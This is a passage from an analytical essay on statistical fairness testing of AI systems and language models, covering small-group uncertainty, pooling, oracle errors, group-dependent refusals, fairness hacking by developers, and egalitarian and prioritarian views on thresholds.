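| Unequal rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the ordinary bootstrap wrongly indicated a real difference between them in every run.

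Lum and colleagues also tried the method on the Adult income dataset, which contains 1994 census records for 48,842 people. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and tested it on 30% of the records. White people made up 86% of the test set, while American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9%, or roughly 130 people. The oldest age group had about 15 people.

The correction mattered most for the true positive rate, which here is the share of high earners the model identifies. This rate is calculated only from high earners, which makes the small groups even smaller. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity by race and by age, but both included zero after the double correction. The model may still have served some groups worse, since a large gap can go undetected in groups this small, but the data no longer supported a confident claim that it did.

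The correction applies to the variance, so a tester whose limit is on the spread can't use it directly. Subtracting the gap expected for equal groups from the measured gap can remove too much. In the example with true rates of 90% and 80%, the tester would subtract about 5 points from an average measured gap of 10.5 and report about half the true difference. Replacing the spread limit with one on the variance or standard deviation can hide one badly treated group. If a system passes 90% of the tests for 19 groups and 60% for the twentieth, the spread is 30 points but the standard deviation is only 6.7.

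### Raising the limit or running more tests

A tester who wants to keep using the spread can scale the limit to the number of groups. The table assumes a system with a true pass rate of 90% in every group. It shows the limit this system would meet 95% of the time with 50 tests per group, and the number of tests per group it would need to meet a 5-point limit just as often. The figures are approximate.

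| Groups | Limit with 50 tests per group | Tests per group with a 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 points | 280 |
| 5 | 16 points | 540 |
| 10 | 19 points | 720 |
| 20 | 21 points | 900 |

Scaling the limit requires no extra resources, but it protects the company and gives the groups less protection. With five groups and a 16-point limit, a system that passes 90% of tests for four groups and 80% for the fifth would be declared fair more than half the time.

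When tests are easy to run, it is better to keep the limit and run more of them. Twenty groups would need about 18,000 tests, which is realistic for a language model if an automatic oracle can score the answers. These numbers of tests are only enough to keep equal systems from failing by bad luck, and an equivalence test would need more.

### Small and intersectional groups

Testers can't always get more data, especially about intersectional groups, which combine several characteristics. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) points out that the number of such groups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 5,000 people would average about five people per combination. The paper proposes a measure of bias that needs less data than two common alternatives, but it acknowledges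 that some groups may be too small for a good estimate.

Small groups can distort the gap even when the tester compares only a few groups. A group with five tests can only have a pass rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. If a large group has a pass rate of 90%, the small group's rate will differ from it by at least 10 points, so the gap will exceed a 5-point limit however the system performs on those five tests.

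*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) calls this sort of effect "jaggedness" and finds it in common measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. As a sample grows, these measures jump up and down instead of improving smoothly, which can exaggerate a disparity or hide one. The chance of a fair verdict can jump too. If a small group also has a true pass rate of 90%, the chance that its measured rate is within 5 points of the large group's is 57% with 19 tests, 75% with 20 and 48% with 21. A company could therefore considerably improve its chance of being declared fair by stopping at 20.

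If a group is small enough, no result can prove that the system disadvantages it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) finds this limit by calculating the share of a group that the system would have to reject before the difference from the overall rejection rate became statistically significant. That share depends on the group's size and the overall rejection rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the analysis.

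A selective employer can reject every member of a small group without producing a statistically significant result. If a system rejects half of all applicants, the probability that it rejects all four members of a group by chance is 0.5^4, or about 6%, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The group needs at least five members for a total rejection to be significant, or at least 14 if the system rejects 80% of all applicants.

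### Pooling information across groups

An analyst can get better estimates for a small group by also using data about similar people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this. One of its examples is software that refers diabetes patients for extra care after they leave hospital, evaluated on data from 5,000 patients. The data include 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 groups by sex, age and race or ethnicity, eight have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25.

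The simplest form of pooling moves each group's measured rate towards the overall average, and moves small groups the furthest. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

pooled rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = true variance between groups ÷ (true variance + group's squared standard error)

Suppose the average pass rate is 90% and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. If a system passes four of six tests for a small group, the measured rate is 67%, but the weight w on that rate is only one seventh, so the pooled rate is 87%. If it passes 400 of 600 tests for a large group, the measured rate is the same, but w is 0.94 and the pooled rate is 68%. The small group's pooled rate is much closer to the average because six tests are weak evidence.

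Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version. Their estimate for Hispanic women over 80 also draws on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The method includes an adjustment for every combination of characteristics, so it can still reproduce a group's own measured rate, but a penalty limits these adjustments to avoid fitting chance errors. In tests on the diabetes data, speech-recognition data and partly artificial data, the method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. It could also outperform simple shrinkage.

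Estimates can be more accurate across many groups and still be poor for one of them. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe how Black women can face discrimination that neither race nor gender explains alone. Pooling works best when a group resembles the other groups that share its characteristics, and an intersectional harm is an exception to that pattern. If the software fails Hispanic women over 80 in a way it fails no one else, six patients may not outweigh the evidence from other groups. Herlihy and colleagues offer tests of whether simpler patterns explain the differences between groups, but these are also likely to miss an exception that affects so few people.

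Himmelreich and colleagues object for a different reason to another form of pooling, which uses Bayesian models. They accept that it may be more accurate than the raw rates, but say it doesn't allow the same statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval. Herlihy and colleagues do provide confidence intervals, which partly answers this concern.

A tester who applies a spread threshold to pooled rates also needs to adjust for the pooling. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 90%, and each group has 50 tests. The measured rates will overstate that spread, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, and the pooled rates will understate it, at about 3.8.

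### Leaving small groups out

The easiest remedy is to exclude groups below a minimum size. This removes the noisiest rates and usually reduces the measured gap, but the excluded people lose the protection of the test. In the diabetes data, a minimum of 25 patients would remove nearly half the groups, and a minimum of 10 would remove eight groups containing at most 72 patients in total. Removing those eight would barely change the overall results, but the hospital would not know whether its software was failing to refer those patients for care. In the Adult data, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

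Excluding small groups most affects people who belong to several minorities. Lum and colleagues warn that it may marginalise them further, and Herlihy and colleagues add that nobody will fix a harm the assessment misses.

Some testers merge small groups into a category such as "other" instead. This keeps the people in the data, but the merged rate can hide one group's poor results, just as a pooled pass rate can.

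If a minimum group size is unavoidable, the tester should fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company with a poor result for a group of 52 people could exclude that group by raising the minimum from 50 to 60. The published verdict should also list the excluded groups, with their sizes, as undecided.

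## Whether a passed test shows that a system is fair

Suppose a tester has enough data on every group, leaves none out, and the system passes. Statistics can then support a claim about how the system scores on probes like those in the test. The further claim that the system is fair depends on four premises:

- The probes resemble what people will use the system for.
- The oracle scores the answers correctly.
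- The score reflects unfair treatment and not something else.
- Nobody fitted the system or the test to produce a pass.

Running more probes of the same kind would not reveal that one of these premises is false.

### Probes and real use

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for a bedtime story or a job reference than to ask whether women are smarter than men, and a stereotype can appear in the story or reference even if the user never raised the subject. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) criticises popular bias benchmarks for relying on templates and multiple-choice questions, and *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) similarly criticises studies that force models into binary choices.

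*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares the results of standard bias tests and realistic tasks for seven language models. The three standard tests, which it calls "trick tests", measured whether the models linked occupations with one gender. The three realistic tasks measured the same bias in bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. The least biased model on the trick tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks about one time in seven, which is what chance would predict. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the tests covered only gender and occupation. Still, the study found no evidence that trick tests predict behaviour, and a buyer who relies on one needs some.

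Elbouanani and colleagues' results are more favorable to artificial probes. They swapped names in real sentences, from sources such as news articles and social media, and in artificial ones. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, the correlation between the two sets of results was between 0.88 and 0.98 in five comparisons, each in three languages. These figures may slightly overstate the agreement, because a language model had rewritten some of the real sentences to remove details such as gender and specific policies.

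These findings are compatible because the artificial sentences gave the model the same task as the real ones, such as judging the tone of a sentence about a politician, whereas a trick test and a bedtime story are different tasks. Artificial probes are probably good enough if they use the same task the system will do. But a high correlation doesn't show that the same threshold works for both kinds of text. If every gap in artificial text were half the size of the matching gap in real text, the correlation would be 1, yet a system with a real gap of 8 points would show a gap of 4 in artificial text and pass a 5-point limit.

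A model's answers to questions about groups are an especially weak guide to how it decides cases about them. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models favoured Western countries over the Global South when classifying otherwise identical sentences. Yet most of these models would probably answer "No" if asked directly whether Western countries deserve more trust. Likewise, a "No" to LangBiTe's question about whether people of a given race are dangerous would not have revealed the changes in priority that the emergency-dispatch audit found when callers described a man as Black or Muslim.

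### Wording, language and length

In the Qwen audit, the verdict depended on the kind of text requested. Even within one task, a small change in the prompt can change the result. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024) added "please do not rely on stereotypes" to their prompts, and measured bias rose in all five models they tested, including by 54% in GPT-3.5. A company that adds a well-meant instruction to its product after passing a test would have to run the test again.

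Jeung and colleagues studied essays, which can contain bias that a one-word answer cannot. They asked each model to explain why one group was better than another at something, such as leadership, and then swapped the groups. They scored the essays from −1, for arguing the opposite of what the prompt suggested, to 2, for strong favouritism. Mistral 7B's average score was 0.56 when it was asked to favour Black people over white people and −0.28 when the groups were reversed, so it tended to argue against the prompt in the second case. The same model would pass LangBiTe's test if it answered "No" when asked whether either group was superior.

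Whether a system passes also depends on the task it is given. *CEB* (2024), a collection of bias tests, rates the toxicity of models' answers on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models had to continue a text, GPT-4 averaged 17 and Llama 3 8B averaged 12. When they had to reply in a conversation, GPT-4 averaged 6 and Llama 3 8B again averaged 12. If the limit were 10, GPT-4 would pass on the conversation task but fail on the continuation task.

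A system that passes in one language may not pass in another. In the tests by Buscemi and colleagues, English scores correlated strongly with German scores (0.86) but weakly with Luxembourgish scores (0.34). Testers can't assume that related languages will give similar results, because the Luxembourgish scores were closer to the Spanish and Catalan scores than to the German ones. Translating a test also leaves its subject matter unchanged. LangBiTe's political questions are mostly about the United States, so a pass in Catalan is little evidence of a model's neutrality on Catalan politics.

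Not every bias changes so easily. Elbouanani and colleagues found in 2026 that the preference for Western countries persisted when they wrote the prompts in Chinese or Russian. Still, every test has to sample something. A driving test covers one route on one day, but people find it useful because a driver's skill carries over fairly well to other streets. A bias score often doesn't carry over to another kind of prompt, so a tester should vary the wording, report the range, and limit the verdict to the uses tested, such as "passed for personnel memos in English".

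Another approach is to search for the questions that elicit the most bias. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* describes a system that writes questions, scores the bias in a model's answers, and refines the questions to increase it. People then check the questions. Passing this test would be stronger evidence of fairness than passing one built from ordinary templates, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because questions chosen to provoke bias can't show how often ordinary users will meet it.

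### Errors in scoring

An oracle can make two mistakes. It can fail unbiased answers, at a rate *a*, or pass biased ones, at a rate *b*. If *p* is the true pass rate:

measured pass rate = *p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*

A system with a true pass rate of 90% reaches 95% if the oracle passes every unbiased answer and half of the biased ones. But if the oracle wrongly fails 6% of unbiased answers, even a perfect system would average 94% and could not reliably meet a 95% threshold.

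Simple rules miss many biased answers. *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* discusses an earlier check that flagged answers to loaded "why" questions if they contained phrases such as "because" and "due to", on the theory that explaining a stereotype means accepting it. A biased answer without those phrases would pass. The study instead takes a majority vote of three judging models. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time. But judges that share training data are likely to share mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

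Judging models also respond to qualities unrelated to fairness. *BiasScope* (2026) lists several, including longer explanations and conventional formatting. If a judge rates the quality of advice to different groups, the tested model could narrow the measured gap by padding the worse advice.

Jeung and colleagues give the best defence of these judges. GPT-4o agreed with 93.3% of their human scores, about as often as people agreed with each other (91.7%). But good overall agreement doesn't guarantee the right verdict on a particular model. For *CEB*, volunteers and GPT-4 both scored conversational answers for stereotyping, from 0 (none) to 100. The table averages the scores for four topics (age, gender, race and religion) and gives the spread between the highest and lowest topic.

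| Model tested | Average, human scores | Average, GPT-4's scores | Spread, human scores | Spread, GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.7 | 16.6 | 12.3 | 7.4 |

GPT-4 gave the two models equal scores for stereotyping, while the volunteers found much less of it in GPT-4's answers. If the spread were limited to 10 points, GPT-4 would pass and Llama 3 would fail on the volunteers' scores, and the results would be reversed on GPT-4's scores. The volunteers scored only 25 answers per topic, so chance may explain part of this difference. *CEB* concludes that GPT-4 generally agrees with people, but that is too generous when a verdict depends on these scores.

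Errors do most damage when they differ by group. In *TRUSTGPT*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) scored answers with Perspective, a Google tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. It rated "Boys are not good at math" at 0.381 and the same sentence about girls at 0.521. A model that wrote identical sentences about boys and girls would therefore appear to treat them differently, though Huang and colleagues count the difference in ratings as an advantage because it reflects a familiar stereotype. Before using an oracle to measure a gap, a tester should run it on answers that differ only in the group named, and have people check a sample for each group to estimate *a* and *b* separately.

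### Refusals that differ by group

Refusals can distort a comparison even when everyone agrees on how to count them. In 2023, Huang and colleagues told eight models to imagine belonging to a group and say something toxic, using 500 prompts per group. ChatGPT refused 64% of the prompts naming Black people, 53% of those naming white people and 46% of those naming Asian people. Vicuna, an open model, refused 85% of the prompts naming men and 66% of those naming women. They left refusals out of the toxicity scores, so ChatGPT's score for Black people came from about 180 answers and the one for Asian people from about 270. The refused prompts may also have been the most likely to produce toxic answers.

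When a model refuses toxic prompts more often for one group than for another, it is unclear which group it treats worse. A model that more often refuses to write abuse in the voice of a Black person may be protecting Black people, or it may be treating any mention of them as a sign of danger, which would inconvenience Black users with ordinary requests. Huang and colleagues treat refusal as a sign of good values in one part of their benchmark and unequal refusal as a possible sign of bias in another. Both readings are reasonable, since the model should have refused the toxic prompts for every group.

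Later studies found the same problem in other forms:

- Jeung and colleagues show GPT-4 declining to argue that men are better at problem-solving, then making the argument for women.
- In *CEB*, Llama 2 7B refused 59% of questions about gender and 93% of those about religion when it had to choose the less stereotyped of two sentences. On an older set of questions about gender, Llama 2 13B scored 100% while refusing more than 99% of them.
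- Yu and colleagues asked a model for deliberately harmful answers in six languages. It refused most often in Hindi, Chinese and Korean, and least often in Spanish and German. Of 135 comparisons between pairs of languages on single topics, only eight showed no significant difference. Asked about pregnant pupils in Mozambique, the model refused in English but recommended expelling them in Spanish.

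A tester could apply a spread threshold to refusal rates. With a 5-point limit, ChatGPT's 18-point spread by race would fail. But Oasst, another of the 2023 models, would pass with a spread of 0.4 points, although it complied with nearly two thirds of the toxic requests. The tester would also need to set limits on refusal rates, as China's standard does.

### Equal answers and unequal facts

Even when an answer is scored correctly, the score may not measure unfairness. For its question about arrests, LangBiTe limits how much a model's stated chances of arrest can differ between religions. If the true chances were 10% for one group and 20% for another, an accurate model's answers would differ by 10 percentage points.

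| Model's answers | Spread | Largest error | Verdict with a 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | None | Fail |
| 15% and 15% | 0 points | 5 points | Pass |
| 2% and 2% | 0 points | 18 points | Pass |

If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, only a model that gives unequal figures is accurate, and it fails the test. A model that gives equal figures hides the discrimination from the people who suffer it and may contradict its own answers to other questions. Morales and colleagues give "Are black people discriminated against white people?" as an example of an observational question, which tests what a model reports about present conditions. A model that answers by acknowledging widespread discrimination can hardly claim that race never affects the chance of arrest.

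There is also a good case for the equal answer. Arrest figures reflect police behavior as well as people's behavior, and a group's average is weak evidence about one person, especially one who has never been arrested. Someone who takes the higher figure as a measure of character may treat that person as a suspect. LangBiTe's prompt also gives no country, age or sex, so there is no correct figure for the model to report, and a higher estimate for Muslims would be a guess based on their religion.

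The right answer depends on how people will use it. Someone studying policing needs the real figures, but an employer should not get a different recommendation because of an applicant's religion, whatever the figures are. Morales and colleagues make the same distinction about hiring, where a system must not reject candidates because of their gender even if 80% of the successful applicants in its training data were of one gender. They test for this with utopian questions, which are about how things should be.

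Utopian questions have clearer answers, but they are easy to answer correctly. Almost any recent model can correctly answer whether employers should discriminate, but it may still rank women's applications lower. For a decision-making system, a tester would learn more from matched applications than from either kind of question. For a system that answers factual questions, the tester could limit how far each answer is from the best available statistic, instead of limiting the spread, and drop the probe if no reliable statistic exists. Jeung and colleagues take a similar precaution by removing prompts that reflect documented differences, such as one comparing the mental health of people with and without mental health conditions.

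### Choosing the test that passes

A developer can often pass a test without changing the system, by trying several versions of the test or repeating it and keeping the best result. If two measures of the gap, three ways of grouping people, four sets of templates and two rules for refusals are all defensible, there are 48 versions of the test to choose from. If each had an independent 10% chance of a pass, the chance of at least one pass would be more than 99%. Real versions overlap, so their results aren't independent and the chance would be lower, but a reader who sees only the published version can't tell how many others failed.

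*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the practice of reporting favourable measures of fairness and suppressing the rest. Its main example is COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based on how often it wrongly labelled people high-risk. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, defended it by comparing how often people with the same label went on to reoffend. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor generally can't be equal on both measures. This makes COMPAS a less clear example than it seems, because Northpointe may have chosen the measure that favoured it, but either choice would have left it open to criticism on the other.

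*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) shows how easily a developer can find a flattering result even when the fairness measure is fixed. The title is short for "discrimination-hacking" and comes from "p-hacking", in which researchers try analyses until one is statistically significant. Black et al. trained four common types of prediction model on mortgage data from Boston and credit data from Germany, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They did this ten times, each time splitting the data at random into training and test sets. The table gives the average gap over the ten splits and the gap on the single split that most favoured logistic regression.

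| Type of model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, chosen division | Credit, average | Credit, chosen division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points | 8.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points | 8.1 points | 5.0 points |

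On the mortgage data, logistic regression had by far the largest average gap but the smallest gap on the chosen division. Under a 7-point limit, it would have been the only model to pass. The credit results are less striking because the four averages are almost the same. Black and colleagues picked these divisions to demonstrate d-hacking, so the experiment shows that it is possible, not that companies do it. A careless developer who tested only once could also have got the same division by chance.

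They also tested what happens when a model is used in a new place. Logistic regression had a gap of 8.7 points on mortgages in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and 30.6 points in a more rural area nearby. In a second test, they trained four types of model to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee. Two of the four met a 5-point limit in California, and none did in Tennessee. A developer who knew this could choose to be tested in California.

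### Training to the threshold

Developers can also change the system so that it passes. This is good if they remove the bias the test was meant to detect, but they may remove only the signs of it that the test measures. Raghavan and Kim fear this will happen when developers optimise hiring software for a ratio of 0.8.

An experiment by Jeung and colleagues shows why it is hard to tell whether a model has become fairer or has only learned to pass the test. They trained a model on 2,000 examples generated by a GPT model, half about women and half about men, each pairing a disrespectful question with a respectful answer. The gap between the model's essays about women and men then shrank by 35%. But the training questions closely resembled the test questions, so the model may mostly have learned how to answer that kind of question. Its accuracy also rose by 1.4 percentage points on BBQ, an established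 multiple-choice test of bias that the training had not targeted. That is a small sign of wider improvement, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things.

LangBiTe is particularly vulnerable to models being trained on the test because anyone can download its templates and expected answers. A developer could train a model on all 300 or so templates and get a nearly perfect score. This could also happen by accident, since companies collect training data from the web. The pass rate of a model released after the templates came out is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than the same pass rate from an older model. The simplest check is to write new templates on the same concerns and see whether the model scores as well on them.

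### Remedies

Hiding a test from developers makes it harder for them to fit their models to it. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators run "discrimination stress tests" using invented applicants whom the developer hasn't seen, much as bank regulators test banks against unannounced crises. They acknowledge that developers can still fit their models to a hidden test, which happens when developers submit many versions and keep whichever scores best. Regulators can limit the number of attempts, report only whether a model passed, and replace the questions regularly. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes like those in the arrest example. A regulator could solve this by publishing each set of questions after retiring it.

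Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a company from moving it after a bad result, but does little to limit the company's other choices about the test. Black and colleagues want developers to register the whole procedure beforehand and keep a record of every analysis they run. Registration is easy to abuse with language models, because a company can run the test privately, confirm that it passes, and then register it. Registration is a much stronger safeguard if someone else draws the probes afterward.

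*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a "multiverse analysis", in which the tester calculates the result under many combinations of reasonable choices instead of one. Passing 46 of the 48 versions above is much stronger evidence of fairness than passing three. The tester still decides which choices are reasonable and could include lenient ones to raise the number of passes, so the report should list every choice.

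If a company published the transcripts of its test, critics could rescore the answers without paying to repeat it. They could count refusals as failures, for example, or apply a stricter oracle. LangBiTe gives its users every prompt and reply, partly because Morales and colleagues recognise that the judging model can make mistakes. However, published transcripts don't reveal the runs that a company chose not to publish, and they make the questions available for training.

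Outside auditors help most when they choose the probes and run the test themselves. Guidehouse could confirm Meta's arithmetic from the figures Meta supplied, but the researchers who bought their own advertisements learned more about what the system did. Black and colleagues also recommend that sellers give customers a simple tool for testing a system on the customers' own data. Such a tool would deal with the move from California to Tennessee better than any central audit, if customers have the time and skill to use it.

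The easiest remedy is to report the margin along with the pass or fail result. American courts expect people who allege discrimination to show that a gap isn't due to chance in the sample, and Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to show the same about a claim of fairness. They recommend using confidence intervals and repeated divisions of the data, as developers already do to check accuracy. On the chosen division of the mortgage data, logistic regression would be 0.3 points under a 7-point limit. If the lender also had to publish the average over all ten divisions, it would have to disclose an average 13 points over the limit.

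## Who may set the number, and on what grounds

A lender whose software exceeds a 7-point limit might ask why the limit isn't 10 points, and a woman the software refused might ask why the rule allows any gap at all. Statistics can show whether a system meets a limit but not whether the limit is right, so they can't answer either question.

### The case for permitting some bias

Morales and colleagues would like language models to show no bias against anyone, but they let LangBiTe's users accept some bias because resources are limited and ethical aims can conflict. Requiring a 100% pass rate on every concern would have ruled out every model on the 2024 leaderboard. The work would then have gone back to people or to older software, which may be more biased and may never have been tested.

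Reducing one kind of failure can also cause another, as when a model avoids expressing prejudice by refusing ordinary questions. Testing takes time and computing power too, so a team that uses more of them to test for religious bias has less left to test for age bias.

The best argument for stating a limit is that it makes a company accountable. Any company that releases an imperfect system has accepted some rate of failure, whether or not it has written the rate down. Once it writes "80%", its customers and critics can ask why it didn't choose 90%. LangBiTe's format for requirements includes a field for the user's reasons, although the software can't check whether they are sound.

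These arguments justify tolerating only failures that are hard to remove. If a developer knows of a biased answer and could correct it in an afternoon, a 97% pass rate is no reason to leave it. A threshold can encourage such neglect, because a team that has reached 95.1% against a threshold of 95% gets no formal credit for improving further.

### Wrongs to particular people

Suppose 10,000 people, 1,000 from each of ten groups, ask a system for advice, and 500 of them get biased answers. The pass rate is 95% whether the system fails 50 people in every group or 500 people in one group, though the second case seems much worse.

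One reason is that when failures are spread evenly, everyone gets the system's benefits at a 5% risk. When they are concentrated, members of one group face a 50% risk and everyone else faces none. Landlords, employers and the police may also treat that group similarly, so each failure adds to the others.

Concentrated failures can also affect the group's standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) distinguishes distributive equality, in which people get equal shares of some good, from relational equality, in which they live together without hierarchy or marginalization. On the relational view, giving half of one group worse advice than everyone else would be a problem even if each bad answer did little harm.

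A minimum pass rate for each group would rule out the concentrated failures, but it would not satisfy the 50 people in every group who still get biased answers. The usual reply is that a threshold helps decide whether anyone should use a system, not whether the system treated a particular person acceptably. American regulators took this view of the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim note that the agencies said their 1978 Guidelines were not meant to resolve individual complaints of discrimination. But the reply works only if people have somewhere to complain. A company that meets a 95% threshold and offers no appeal may leave one user in 20 with a biased answer and no remedy.

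Severity raises a harder problem. Suppose one system gives slightly condescending answers to 50 of 1,000 emergency callers, and another fails only one of 1,000, but that failure keeps the police away from a stabbing. Their pass rates are 95% and 99.9%. Weighting the stabbing failure more than 50 times as heavily as a condescending answer would reverse the ranking, but some philosophers doubt that any weight is right. T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. The station could rescue him at once only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon argued that it should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss is nearly as bad as the man's pain.

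If Scanlon is right, no number of condescending answers is as bad as one ignored stabbing, so grave failures need their own limit. Testers cannot confirm that a system meets the obvious limit, zero, because even after 100,000 tests without a grave failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 33,000. Even someone who refuses to trade grave harms against slight ones must therefore accept a small chance of a grave harm or do without the system.

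### Lower standards for some groups

Morales and colleagues imagine a team whose training data represents people of different races unevenly and who can't gather or process more data. The requirements engineer might then set a pass-rate threshold of 95% for gender but 80% for race. The model could fail up to 20% of its tests about race, four times the share allowed for gender.

There is a case for setting a lower threshold for race than for sexism. If the team can't reach 95% on race, a uniform 95% threshold would block a product that might help people of every race. A uniform 80% threshold would treat the two concerns alike but weaken the protection against sexism.

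Unequal thresholds also don't always mean unequal protection. If the tests about race are harder than the tests about gender, a model that passes 80% of the race tests and 95% of the gender tests may still be less prejudiced about race than about gender. But the engineer in the example lowers the threshold because of the data, not because the tests are harder.

Difficulty may excuse the team from blame, but it doesn't make the product any better for the people who use it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) mentions pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. During the Covid-19 pandemic, these devices overestimated oxygen levels in patients from ethnic minorities, which delayed their treatment. The delay was just as dangerous even if accurate readings on dark skin are hard to achieve.

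A lack of data often results from earlier unequal treatment. A medical system may perform worse for Black patients because its developers trained it mostly on white patients, or because Black patients' records are less accessible. Lowering the threshold because of that shortage would use earlier neglect to justify more of it, and would remove an incentive for the developer to collect better data. With separate thresholds, it is also unclear whether a biased answer about Black women counts towards the 95% or the 80%.

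A team that can't get the data could instead keep the model out of decisions such as hiring, or have people check more of its answers. If it still wants a lower threshold, a temporary exception is easier to defend than a permanent one, as long as the team uses the time to fill the gap in its data. It should also ask the people who would bear the extra failures whether they would accept them, since they may prefer an imperfect product to none.

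### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A developer can meet a spread limit by making a system worse for the group it serves best. Philosophers call this levelling down.

Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of imaginary software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it misses 300 of 1,000 future cancers among Black patients and 100 of 1,000 among white patients. The developers change the label from low risk to high risk for some of the Black patients about whom the software is least certain. The software now misses 200 cancers among Black patients, but the change leads to some unnecessary scans, and the developers decide that relabeling more patients would cause too many.

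The gap is still 10 points. The developers could meet a 5-point limit by changing some white patients' labels from high risk to low risk. The software would then miss 150 cancers among white patients instead of 100, and no Black patient would be better off.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Fairness software usually searches for the most accurate model within a permitted gap. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some, so the most accurate solution tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn's guide with three different fairness measures, and each time one group's rate fell. They caution that such a fall counts as levelling down only if the other group's gain didn't require it. Most fairness reports state the gap but not each group's rate, so readers can't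 check.

Developers may even level down when no real gap exists. Lum and colleagues warn that a company that mistakes chance variation for a disparity and retrains its model will probably make the model less useful to every group.

The strength of the objection depends on what the system distributes. Detecting cancer in white patients takes nothing away from Black patients, so there is no reason to do it less well. Jobs are different, because an employer with 100 vacancies has to hire fewer men in order to hire more women.

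It also matters why someone imposes an equal loss. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Black and white residents both lost access, but the city had made clear that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. Benton County, Oregon, planned to let same-sex couples marry, faced a lawsuit to stop it, and suspended all marriage licences while the dispute continued. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this as a defensible use of levelling down because the county meant it to be temporary and to help same-sex couples gain the right to marry. The gap in access was zero in both places, so a spread limit could not distinguish the two cases.

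### Equality, priority and having enough

In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) compares three outcomes, using numbers to represent how well off people are: everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cared only about equality would choose 150 for everyone, even though everyone could have at least 199. A tester whose only criterion is a spread limit of zero would make the same choice.

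Most egalitarians also value well-being, so they can oppose levelling down overall. But Parfit points out that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must see something good in levelling down. On that view, if half the population were blind, blinding the other half would be an improvement in one respect. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, accepts this but denies that we should blind anyone, because equality isn't all that matters. Other egalitarians say that the worse off have a claim to be raised up but no claim for others to be brought down. Parfit thought this objection to egalitarianism had great force but was not decisive.

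Parfit's alternative is the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who have difficulty breathing but would have just as much difficulty if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a tester should care about a group's low pass rate because it is low, not because another group's is higher.

A minimum pass rate for each group is closer to sufficientarianism, the view that people should have enough. According to Timmer (2021), sufficientarians hold that having enough is valuable (the positive thesis). They add either that no other rules of distribution apply once people have enough (the negative thesis) or that the reasons for helping people change at that point (the shift thesis).

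The table shows how these views can favour different systems. It uses two groups of equal size and pass rates to measure how well each group fares. This is a simplification, because each unit in Parfit's examples is an equal benefit, and an extra point on a pass rate may not be.

| System | Pass rate, group A | Pass rate, group B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
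| Y | 85% | 95% | 10 points | 90% |
| Z | 82% | 99% | 17 points | 90.5% |

Only X meets a spread limit of 5 points, although it is worse for both groups than either Y or Z. A tester who wants the highest average would choose Z. On the priority view, Y is better than Z if a point for group A matters more than 4/3 as much as a point for group B, because moving from Z to Y gains 3 points for A and loses 4 for B. All three systems meet a minimum of 80% for each group, so a tester who applies only that minimum has no reason to prefer any of them.

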